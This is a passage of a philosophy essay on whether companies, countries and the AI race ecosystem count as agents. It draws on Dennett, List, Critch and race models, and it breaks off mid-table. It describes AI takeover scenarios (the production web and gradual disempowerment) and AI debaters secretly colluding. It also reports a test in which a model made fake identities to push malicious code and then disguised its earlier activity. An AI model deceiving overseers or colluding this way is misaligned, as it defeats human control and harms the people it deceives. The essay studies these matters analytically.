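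The actor and critic have no spokesperson and make no commitments as a pair. If the pair is an agent, then agents made of software need not be conversable, even if groups of people must be. But the single-agent model has no part that corresponds to the critic, so it doesn't cover experiments on the critic alone. If someone froze the critic's scores and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1, and an observer who expected the pair to seek the reward would be wrong. A group may therefore count as one agent for some interventions and not for others.

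A group can want the same thing without counting as a single agent. In another example, two players each choose 0 or 1 and always receive the same payoff: 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Once both have chosen 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The players form a collective agent if each chooses assuming the other will adapt. Similarly, AI developers who all preferred a slower race could be stuck in a fast one, and their shared preference would not make them a single agent.

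### Whether everything maximises something

The lectern example has a mathematical version. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every strategy is a best response, so everything counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a description makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantial ones. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts, meaning that the way its decision depends on the information it receives must change when other mechanisms change. This excludes the lectern, which does the same thing in every context.

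If the can-collecting robot has a fixed program, the rule connecting what it detects to what it does never changes. It would therefore fail this condition and not count as a non-trivial agent, although it meets List's three conditions. A company that rewrites its plans when its market changes would easily meet the condition.

In another respect, the condition is too weak. A system that changes its behaviour at random from one context to the next still counts as an agent under the constant utility function, and as a non-trivial one because its behaviour varies. Excluding such cases requires that the proposed goal also rule out some of what the system might have done. Dennett's answer about the lectern implies this requirement, since a goal compatible with any behaviour gives no new predictions.

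Using the non-triviality condition, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that some groups can't be agents. The simple model must be a strong abstraction, meaning that every intervention on it corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model. Two further conditions apply to the supposed agent:

- The parts that make it up have fixed rules, which stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
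- The simple model preserves every distinction in the information on which the supposed agent acts.

If both hold, the whole is not a non-trivial agent, because parts with fixed rules respond to the same information in the same way in any context, and so the whole does too. The second condition rules out cases where a fixed rule only appears to change. Suppose a gatekeeper always admits cars and always stops lorries. If a model records only that "a vehicle" arrived, the gatekeeper will seem to grow stricter on days with more lorries.

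This result could help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method fails if the debaters secretly cooperate, and the result offers a way to rule out some forms of joint goal-seeking. It does not rule out an ecosystem-level agent in the AI race, because developers don't follow fixed rules but revise their strategies when rivals, prices or laws change. It also does not show that parts that respond in this way add up to an agent.

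### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, to find out when a country behaves like one agent. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens thus benefit from some pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and suffer from the total. The interventions reduced a by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

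The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same form. The researchers first estimated how each country responds to total pollution. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into a change in the country's preferences, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without intervention. The table gives the average errors, summed over the five countries.

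| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments remove any incentive for citizens to lie about their preferences, and each country chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. The sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so the country is exactly an agent by construction. The small error measures how well the network learned the translation. Median voting is more informative because the simple model fitted well even though nothing guaranteed that it would.

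Under the third rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country. The agent model did worse than the baseline, which Jørgensen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning a translation for this rule. In any single draw, the country pursues one person's goals perfectly, but its goals change from one draw to the next, as a company's would if a different executive took control each morning.

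The simulation shows that the way a group combines its members' preferences can determine whether an observer can predict the group as one agent. It is not evidence about real countries or companies. The researchers chose the utility functions and number ranges, gave countries and citizens utilities of the same form, and assumed that everyone responds optimally. They present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism.

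The citizens never misreport their preferences either. Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that members of real groups often have reason to misrepresent their views on minor questions to get their way on major ones. The group may then form false beliefs, and treating it as an agent may not help predict it.

The baseline is also a weak comparison because it ignores the interventions. A network trained to predict pollution directly, without assuming that countries have goals, would be a stronger one. The simulation doesn't include such a network, so it shows that the agent model predicts well under two of the rules, but not that it predicts best.

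### Whether the five countries are one agent together

The five countries resemble competing developers, and the world they make up resembles the ecosystem. Jørgensen and colleagues treat only the countries as agents, but we can use their equations to apply the same test to the whole world.

Suppose that total pollution, Q, does the same harm, DQ², to each of the five countries. Let A and B be a country's versions of the citizens' a and b. Each country pollutes until its marginal benefit equals its marginal harm, so A − 2Bq − 2DQ = 0, where q is its own pollution. A single agent that controlled all five levels and maximised the sum of every country's Aq − Bq², minus DQ², would choose levels that satisfy the same five equations. It would also respond in the same way to any change in the countries' benefits, so the world passes the test as a non-trivial agent, although it has no government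 and nobody speaks for it.

The test ascribes a peculiar goal to this world. Five countries suffer the harm, but the imagined agent counts it only once, so it pollutes more than an agent that cared about all five would. No country has this goal. Economists likewise describe some competitive markets as if they maximised a single quantity, without supposing that the markets want anything.

A follower of Dennett could accept that this world is an agent, but could more plausibly require that the predictions hold under a wider range of interventions. If the countries became able to sign an enforceable treaty to pollute less, they could all gain from it, so self-interested governments would have reason to sign. A single agent with the peculiar goal would have no reason to change anything. The world's apparent goal depends on the countries being unable to make binding agreements, whereas each country's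 own goal would stay the same under the treaty and explain why it signed.

*Folk-Psychological Explanations* proposes another restriction, that a system genuinely has goals only if some range of its behaviour fits a single account in terms of goals and does not fit any single mechanistic generalisation. A thermostat fails because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The ecosystem might pass, since no one mechanism explains hiring researchers, lending money and building data centres. But the condition doesn't settle whether the goals that unify this behaviour belong to the ecosystem or to its participants.

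### What a test of AI developers would involve

To apply the test to the AI race, a researcher would first need a detailed model of the participants, covering how much each developer spends on training and safety, the terms on which investors and chip makers supply it, and the rules governments impose. The simple model would replace all the participants with one decision-maker, whose choices might be the total computing power used for training and the date of each major advance. The researcher would have to specify its goal precisely and in advance, such as increasing the capabilities of the best model as fast as resources allow. "Continuing the race" is too vague, because almost any outcome would satisfy it.

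The researcher would then compare the two models under changes such as a chip shortage, higher borrowing costs or the closure of a leading developer, using some of these events to fit the single-agent model and others to test it. The researcher should also compare it with a model in which each developer pursues its own goal, since both predict that rivals would take over a closed developer's customers. If the single-agent model is less accurate, it would have to be much easier to use to be the better choice.

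Lack of data would be a serious obstacle. The pollution study had 1,000 simulated interventions for training, whereas the AI industry has experienced only a few large shocks, often several at once. AI developers also change their plans constantly, but the framework describes solutions in which every strategy has settled, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not naturally capture learning or strategies that cycle. A single company is easier to study because it makes many budget, hiring and release decisions under one set of procedures, and an outsider with access to its records could check whether a proposed goal predicts those decisions.

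A binding and verifiable agreement to slow down would be the most informative test of whether the ecosystem has a goal of its own. If developers, investors and governments are each pursuing their own interests, and the agreement makes restraint serve those interests, most of them should comply and the race should slow. If they instead kept finding new ways to speed up, even where this left each of them worse off, that would be some evidence of a goal at the level of the ecosystem.

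## The case that the race is a process and not an agent

A race can keep going in one direction even if no participant and no larger agent wants the result. People who describe the AI race as a process accept that it is robust, but they attribute this to the participants' situation, much as Pettit explains steady market prices by traders who each look for a good deal. On this view, the ecosystem can be dangerous and predictable without having a goal.

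### A walk to a restaurant and a web of companies

Critch described robust agent-agnostic processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A process is robust if it carries on when someone disturbs it, and agent-agnostic if it matters little which agents carry out which steps. Critch's first example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is at the front chooses the path, but that person can change along the way. Critch adds that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

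The walk illustrates robustness well, but every walker intends to reach the restaurant, so it is an ordinary joint action. The "production web", a story that Critch tells in several versions, is a better example of a process that nobody aims at.

In the first version, competing firms sell software that helps managers run their companies. The software soon replaces many managers, and companies that automate less fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies do harm. By the time people agree that the companies threaten human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies go on to use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need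 but machines don't.

Critch then changes who does what, and humanity dies out in every version. In the second version, companies automate engineering before management. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose influence. A much faster version replaces the companies with self-running software organisations.

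Since Critch wrote all the endings, their similarity is not evidence that the real economy would behave this way. One reader who admired the post objected that it assumes companies always make the most efficient change, when large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. The stories are more useful for separating two explanations of the same events. One is that many agents together destroyed humanity, with none primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people from control. Critch considers the two compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of a human body, and thinks each suggests different remedies. He also gives a less fictional example of an agent-agnostic process, in which AI companies lower their safety standards because any company that keeps to them falls behind.

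### Competition as a control loop

Critch reasons that if a process is robust, some control loop probably keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Competition also corrects departures from a pattern. A company that keeps slow human managers loses business to a faster rival, and then either automates or shrinks. Someone who notices this loop can predict that companies will automate management without knowing which will do it first.

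Competition is only partly like a thermostat, because it has no target setting. A company needs to be faster than its rivals, so the pressure doesn't stop at any particular speed. If all the rivals slowed down equally, none would lose business to another, although each could still gain by speeding up again.

Critch explicitly advises against treating agent-agnostic processes as agents, because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. When he writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, he keeps the word in quotation marks. For readers who do want to call such processes agents, he offers an informal definition. A process that runs on "host" agents is itself an agent if it meets two conditions:

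- Its boundary with its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of its hosts.
- It tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with the part of it that runs on one host.

The AI race probably meets both conditions. Its boundary would include a chip maker's sales to AI developers but not its sales to gamers, and the race would survive the loss of one chip maker. But the walk to the restaurant meets them too. It includes each person's walking but not their phone calls, and it continues if any one walker gets distracted. Neither condition involves anything like a belief or a goal, so the definition relabels robust processes without giving a reason to think they want anything.

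### A race between teams that all want to avoid disaster

The stories don't explain how sensible participants could produce an outcome they all dislike. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) answers this with a mathematical model whose only agents are the competing teams.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If µ is large,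 capability matters much more to a team's score than skipping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all teams choose the same level of safety. One team then considers reducing its safety by a small amount, ε.

1. The reduction raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
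2. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. The expected loss is ε/n.
3. The team keeps cutting precautions as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The two are equal when s = µ/(en), and at that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.08, because it has a one-in-five chance of winning and a 40% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If all five took full precautions, each would expect 0.2, but any one of them could then gain by cutting its precautions a little. A single agent that controlled all five teams and cared about their combined payoff would choose full precautions, so the race does not behave like that agent.

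The formula depends on the number of teams but not on who they are, and in this sense the model is agent-agnostic. If one of the five teams left and an identical team replaced it, the risk would stay at 60%, but without a replacement it would fall to 50%. One developer's withdrawal could therefore make the race safer without ending it.

More knowledge usually makes things worse. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and relies on its skill if it is strong. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is dangerous. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

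| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the risk in every row, but it does not always do so. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, moving from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. More information does not always increase the risk either. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

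In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out this effect because each team chooses only once, so it would be unsafe to advise developers to keep their progress secret based on that model alone. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing while a high risk rules it out, as one would expect if the racing comes from the firms' own calculations.

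Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to competition in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain these choices. A small set of simple strategies, each followed by an individual player, could reproduce the pattern. Because the game was highly simplified, it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how strongly the mechanism affects real developers.

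The incentives to race are also in dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common claim that each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, underestimate the dangers and overlook how racing provokes rivals to race. If that is right, the race may continue partly because its participants are mistaken about their own interests. Persuasion could then stop it more easily, but the explanation for the race would still be its participants' beliefs and choices rather than a goal of its own.

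### When institutions stop needing people

The race model covers a single contest with one winner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, the state and culture over a longer period. It argues that these institutions serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't function without human work and thought, which ties them to human needs even when nobody tries to steer them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

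AI could weaken both ties. People whose work nobody needs lose their wages and the power to strike. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, just as governments with large oil revenues often depend less on their citizens' support. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. Harmful ideas have so far needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do, but ideas that spread between AI systems would not have this limit.

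Nobody has to plan any of this. Managers and officials replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and competitors displace those who refuse. One institution also cannot easily rescue another. A government could tax AI companies to support people who have lost their wages, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

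Their argument rests mainly on incentives and historical parallels, so it explains how such a drift could happen better than it shows how likely it is. The process view of the ecosystem is compatible with Pettit's view of the company, because a developer could be a group agent with goals of its own, and the drift could result from many such agents each responding to its own incentives.

### Moloch

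Bloggers and AI researchers often call this kind of mechanism "Moloch", after the god that Allen Ginsberg blames for the horrors of modern life in his poem *Howl*. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised this use in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which discusses "multipolar traps", in which those competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else of value. Once some do, the others must follow or lose, and everyone may end up worse off.

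Alexander asks who keeps the system going if everyone hates it, and the answer in the poem is Moloch. In a passage quoted in *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the blog Language Log, he explains that giving the trap a name and a will "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent". A reader who looks for the villain finds only people responding to one another. Someone who says "Moloch wants the AI race to continue" and means it literally has therefore misunderstood the image.

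*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the traps depend on people being entirely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would let kindness win in many cases. The race model suggests that the change would have to be larger. Enmity differs from selfishness but has a similar effect, since a team with less enmity minds less if another team wins. With five teams that know nobody's capability and µ = 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.95 lowers the risk of disaster only from 60% to about 58%, while reducing it to 0.5 lowers the risk to 20%.

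### Whether companies would abandon their owners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised an objection in the discussion that followed Critch's post. If each company's AI systems did what its shareholders wanted, competition would still force the company to automate and invest heavily, but it wouldn't determine what the company did with the proceeds. An aligned company could compete as hard as any other and then use its wealth for its owners, who would presumably want food, water and air. Christiano argues that if the owners of the production web end up with nothing, their AI systems must have been misaligned, so the story illustrates misalignment rather than competition.

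Christiano also thinks that looking after people would cost a company very little. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests 95%. He estimates that the owner's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by closer to a third. Either way, the owner ends up thousands of times richer than before.

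Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can erode it. In his example, an automated chief executive at first consults the board regularly. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the system to hold fewer, even after the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. His own story of how AI could go wrong, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, resembles Critch's in many ways, but he wrote it to explore what might happen if alignment turns out to be hard.

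Much of this dispute is about which research would help most, and the two men agree that competition pushes companies to produce and invest. Their exchange is more relevant to agency where Critch suggests that the parts of rival societies devoted to production might cooperate so well with each other that they overwhelm everyone else. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its best methods to Chinese rivals to raise total production would lose money, and competition would eliminate it. If Christiano is right, the production web has no tendency to make its members serve it, and in that respect it resembles a market.

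### Whether the people at the top would lose control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, critiques Kulveit and colleagues' argument in detail. He accepts that most people could lose power as their work loses its value, but doubts that everyone would. Some people will still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. A few governments and companies lead AI development, so only a few dozen people would need to agree to slow it down. If alignment is solved, truthful AI advisers could warn those people of what was coming. Davidson concludes that the story is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few humans end up with most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

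Kulveit replied that large states and corporations are "superagents", and that the person nominally in charge of one often serves it more than controls it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how much it collects or how the government uses the money. If an AI system is loyal to a state, the state's leaders might likewise end up approving decisions they no longer make. Ownership also offers limited protection, because it depends on a state to enforce it and because AI systems that produce most of a society's culture could change what owners want.

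The example of the king is weaker than it looks because, as another participant pointed out, English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual drift. Davidson also asked why leaders wouldn't change their AI systems if they saw the systems becoming loyal to the state instead of to them.

A better answer, from one of Kulveit's co-authors, is that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and then let their AI take over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, because even someone who cares about the distant future has to stay powerful in the meantime. Leaders who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair way. Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view by imagining about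 twenty leading companies and several rival blocs, whose members gradually adopted beliefs that justified what competition rewarded. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still less worrying than AI systems that seek power.

Davidson's point about the small number of leaders matters whether Davidson or Critch is right about the danger. If a few dozen people could stop the race by agreement, the race can withstand changes to only one participant at a time. Losing one of Critch's walkers likewise makes little difference, but they all turn back if the group changes its mind.

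### Whether a loop without representations can have a goal

A follower of Dennett and a defender of the process view could agree on every prediction about the race and still disagree about whether it has a goal. Dennett would answer that question from the predictions alone, but a defender of the process view can side with List and ask what in the ecosystem functions as its beliefs and goals.

The race's effects on people are not enough to show that it is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that, in a very broad sense, agency exists wherever things affect one another. The race acts on developers in that sense, but so does a flood on houses. The usual, narrower sense of agency concerns intentional action.

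The ecosystem does contain something like shared beliefs. When chips become scarce, their price rises and developers everywhere look for ways to use fewer, so the price both reflects a fact about the world and guides behaviour. It is much harder to find anything that works like a goal. An engineer could reprogram the can-collecting robot to collect bottles, and it would use the same map of the room for the new purpose. To redirect the AI race, somebody would have to change what investors, developers and governments stand to gain. These rewards affect the race only through participants who want them, even if one could call them the ecosystem's goal. By this standard even a thermostat is closer to being an agent than the AI race is, because it has a target temperature that someone can change directly.

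Dennett's followers can object that a goal need not be located in any one part of a system. No single neuron contains a person's wish to become a doctor, and a goal might be spread across an ecosystem in the same way. This is a good objection, and it means that failing to find an ecosystem-level goal written down somewhere does not rule one out. But the participants in the race, unlike neurons, have aims of their own that could explain what the whole system does. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, those aims are enough to produce a reckless race.

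## The case that only individuals have minds and goals

If the participants' own aims are enough to explain the AI race, then the aims of directors, employees and investors may be enough to explain what a company does. Eliminativists about group agency draw this conclusion. They accept that people can say "the company wants to release the model", but they think only facts about individual people can make such a sentence true.

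Some who hold this view argue that only a conscious being can have a mind, and others that a group's attitudes would explain nothing that its members' attitudes don't already explain. When AI models do part of a company's work, anyone who reduces the company to its people has to either count the models as additional agents or treat them as tools and trace everything they do back to a person.

### Sharing an intention without sharing a mind

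Searle thinks "we intend" is a basic form of thought that can't be broken down into "I intend" plus beliefs about other people. In one of his examples, business school graduates believe that people help humanity most by pursuing their own selfish interests. If each graduate privately decides to help humanity this way, knowing that the others have decided the same, they do not share an intention. If they make a pact on graduation day to do it together, they do share one, even though they then behave in exactly the same way. Each "we intend" is still in one graduate's head, and Searle allows that a person could even have such an intention by mistake, while acting alone.

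Bratman builds shared intentions out of ordinary individual plans. Suppose a manager at an AI developer and a manager at a chip maker are planning a data centre. Roughly speaking, they share an intention to build it if four conditions hold:

1. Each intends that they build it.
2. Each intends this to come about through the other's intention as well as their own.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, so that it is possible to carry out all of them.
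4. All of this is out in the open between them.

If one person plans to open a data centre in March and another plans to deliver its chips in June, they have to adjust their plans. Each person's plan guides and limits the other's, and no third mind is needed to coordinate them.

*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) adds an evolutionary account from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Wild chimpanzees coordinate their positions when they hunt monkeys, but each wants the prey for itself. About two million years ago, early humans had to hunt together or starve, and they learned to pursue a common goal in which each hunter had a role. About 150,000 years ago, groups became too large for everyone to know everyone else, and people came to rely on norms that all members knew, so strangers could cooperate. A new employee uses the same ability when they understand what a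 release approval means without having met the person who signs it. Spiegel concludes that group behaviour is individuals synchronising with one another, and that there is no further entity to explain. By this account, rival AI developers are more like the chimpanzees than the human hunters, because they respond to one another without pursuing a common goal.

List and Pettit can accept nearly all of this, since they agree that joint action need not create a new agent. They disagree with Bratman about companies that act on intentions few of their staff share. A safety researcher may oppose a model's release but still complete the tests for it. Because she does not intend that the company release the model, the staff as a whole do not meet Bratman's conditions, yet the company releases it. In his later work on institutions, Bratman allows that an organisation's rules and procedures can give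 it intentions even when its members disagree. He therefore rejects group minds, but not every kind of organisational agency.

Searle and Bratman would also disagree about whether an AI model can share an intention. An engineer who works with a coding model may think "we are fixing this bug". Searle denies that running a program is enough to give a machine a mind, so on his view the engineer has a we-intention that the model doesn't share. Bratman identifies plans by what they do, such as settling a question and ruling out later options. On his account, a model that kept to a plan and adjusted it to fit the engineer's could in principle share the intention, but it would also have to intend that the engineer's own intention play a part, which is a demanding condition.

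### One sentence about a company, many people

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks that the grammar of sentences about groups is misleading. "We carried a sofa upstairs" can mean two things:

- **Separately:** for each of us, there is an event of carrying a sofa upstairs that this person alone brought about.
- **Together:** there is one event of carrying a sofa upstairs, and each of us, and nobody else, helped to bring it about.

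The two readings differ in the number of events. In both, the only agents are individual people, so a sentence can describe something a group did together without mentioning a group agent.

Companies are harder to analyse in this way, because a company's name is singular and the company can outlast everyone who works there. Ludwig addresses this in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) with the idea of a status role. A banknote has a status function, which means it works as money because people collectively accept it as money. A status role is a status function that a person, such as a judge or chief executive, carries out partly by acting intentionally in that role.

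The sentence "the company decided to release the model" might then break down as follows:

1. The people at the company accept rules that create certain roles and specify what counts as a decision.
2. The members of a committee each vote, and most of them recommend a release.
3. The chief executive signs the approval, intending to use the authority of the role.
4. The others accept that the signature settles the matter, and an engineer makes the model available.

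The analysis does not require the company itself to have performed a mental act of deciding. It also explains why a company seems to exist independently of its members, since its roles stay the same while different people fill them.

A realist about group agents can accept this translation and still deny that it eliminates the company's goals. An engineer could describe everything a can-collecting robot does by listing the states of its circuits, and the robot would still have a goal in List's sense. Ludwig's analysis also works better for decisions than for lasting beliefs. Suppose four teams each check a model for one kind of danger, and a manager combines their reports into a statement that the model is safe. Perhaps nobody has examined all the evidence or formed an opinion about the model's overall safety. Ludwig could say that "the company believes the model is safe" means that people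 in certain roles have to proceed as though it is safe. But List could reply that a record that guides the staff in this way is what he means by a company's belief.

Suppose a developer lets an AI model approve routine changes to its software. By the definition of a status role, the model occupies one if it acts intentionally when it approves a change, and some of the company's decisions then involve an agent that is not a person. If it does not act intentionally, it has only a status function, like a traffic light, and the decisions belong to the people who gave its approvals their authority. Those people's intentions explain why the approvals count, but not why the model approved one change and rejected another, because it is possible that nobody looked at either.

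### Real minds and as-if minds

Velasquez argued in 1983 that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation merely shapes and carries out what they intend. According to Fourie, he later refined this by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. A person has "intrinsic" intentionality, because beliefs and purposes literally reside in the person's conscious mind. A corporation has intentionality only in an as-if sense. People may describe it by analogy with a human being, as when an analyst says that a developer "fears" losing its lead, or they may declare that everyone is to treat it as if it had intentions, as lawmakers often do.

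List's definition of an agent doesn't mention consciousness, so he and Velasquez could agree on every fact about a company and still use the word "intention" differently. Velasquez needs a further argument to show that a state can guide action as a goal does only if somebody is conscious of it. The can-collecting robot is a counterexample to this claim if one accepts that it has a goal.

The behaviour of AI models also makes it harder to claim that every action originates in a person. Fourie recounts a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a goal. The model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. People built the model and set its goal, but they may not have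 intended it to create fake identities.

Velasquez could answer that this was an accident, like the malfunction of a factory robot, and not an action. That position is consistent, but it leaves out that the fake identities make sense as a means of getting the code approved, whereas a malfunction need not be a means to anything. The incident therefore gives some reason to call the model an agent in List's minimal sense, though no reason to think it is conscious.

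Some theorists, called "enactivists", tie agency to life instead of consciousness. According to Fourie, they hold that an agent must maintain its own boundary, have standards of success that come from what it needs to exist, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. In 2025, Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to then-current language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

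Like Velasquez, Searle emphasizes consciousness. He thinks that an unconscious state can be a belief only if it could in principle become conscious. If Searle and Velasquez are right, evidence about a developer's budgets or release decisions cannot show that it has beliefs. We would also need a theory of which systems are conscious. That theory might imply that software can be conscious and companies cannot, in which case a company with no intentions of its own might be running models that have them.

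A related objection is that ordinary agents are due a kind of moral concern that corporations are not. *Zombies Incorporated* defends this argument, which is a problem for any account of corporate agency that implies corporations deserve such concern. Accounts that set a low standard for agency can avoid the problem, because they don't imply that we owe this concern to every agent, including the can-collecting robot.

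The other critics' arguments don't depend on consciousness. Spiegel explicitly sets it aside, and Ludwig's argument is about what sentences mean and how roles work. Some critics object that group attitudes explain nothing, and the relevant evidence there is whether such attitudes help anyone explain or predict what a group does.

### Whether a group's beliefs do any work

The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that we should not posit mental states in a group unless they explain something that individuals' mental states do not. Suppose a developer "believes" that a rival will release a model in May, and brings its own release forward. An analyst read the rival's job advertisements and wrote a memo, executives read the memo and changed the schedule, and engineers read the schedule and started working weekends. The beliefs of these people, and the documents that passed between them, explain every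 step, so there is no reason to posit a further belief held by the company.

One reply uses Dennett's example of a stockbroker whose movements can be fully described in physical terms. If that description doesn't rule out the broker having beliefs, it is unclear why a description of what a company's staff do would rule out the company having them.

Spiegel thinks the comparison fails because nobody has a scientific theory that derives a person's thoughts from the activity of neurons, whereas social scientists can already derive much group behaviour from what individuals do. List and Pettit acknowledge that we describe both groups and their members in terms of beliefs and desires, but don't describe neurons that way. They still consider the two cases similar enough, while Spiegel sees no reason to attribute beliefs to a group when its members' beliefs already explain what happened.

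Spiegel also distinguishes two kinds of simplicity. Talking about a group is often simpler than talking about thousands of people, but that convenience does not show that the group exists as an agent. A theory that posits only individuals is simpler in that it contains fewer kinds of thing. She compares groups to heat. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas far more briefly than a description of every particle would, but physicists can derive them from the statistics of the particles. She does not rule out that AI-assisted research could make it increasingly possible to describe collective behaviour in terms of individuals too.

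The comparison with heat does not fully support Spiegel's conclusion. Physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles don't infer that gases have no temperature. Similarly, a company's goal might be real and consist entirely of its people's attitudes and procedures. Her argument is stronger against the view that a company's goal is something beyond these. It also weakens List's appeal to science. Both think we should believe in whatever our best theories require, but Spiegel takes the best theory of group behaviour to be Tomasello's, which requires only individuals.

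Much then depends on what counts as an individual-level explanation. The memo and the schedule in Rupert's case are not in anyone's head. If the engineers changed jobs, their replacements would follow the same schedule without knowing why it was written. A critic can't explain what the replacements do without including these documents, and including them brings in a good part of what List would call the company's representations and goals.

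Rupert's standard also creates a problem for the view that only humans have minds. Suppose a model rather than an analyst had read the advertisements and written the memo. No person would have believed in the May release until the executives read about it, so the explanation would have to begin with a state inside the model. If we attribute mental states because they explain things, we have more reason to count this state as mental than to attribute a belief to the company.

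### Group agents as useful fictions

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, starts from Dennett's principle that we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. Moen argues that individuals' attitudes are enough to make sense of what groups do, so a group agent can be at most a useful fiction. He examines three kinds of fiction that Pettit identified and rejected in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). The table applies them to an AI developer.

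| Kind of fiction | What "the company believes the model is safe" would mean | Pettit's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
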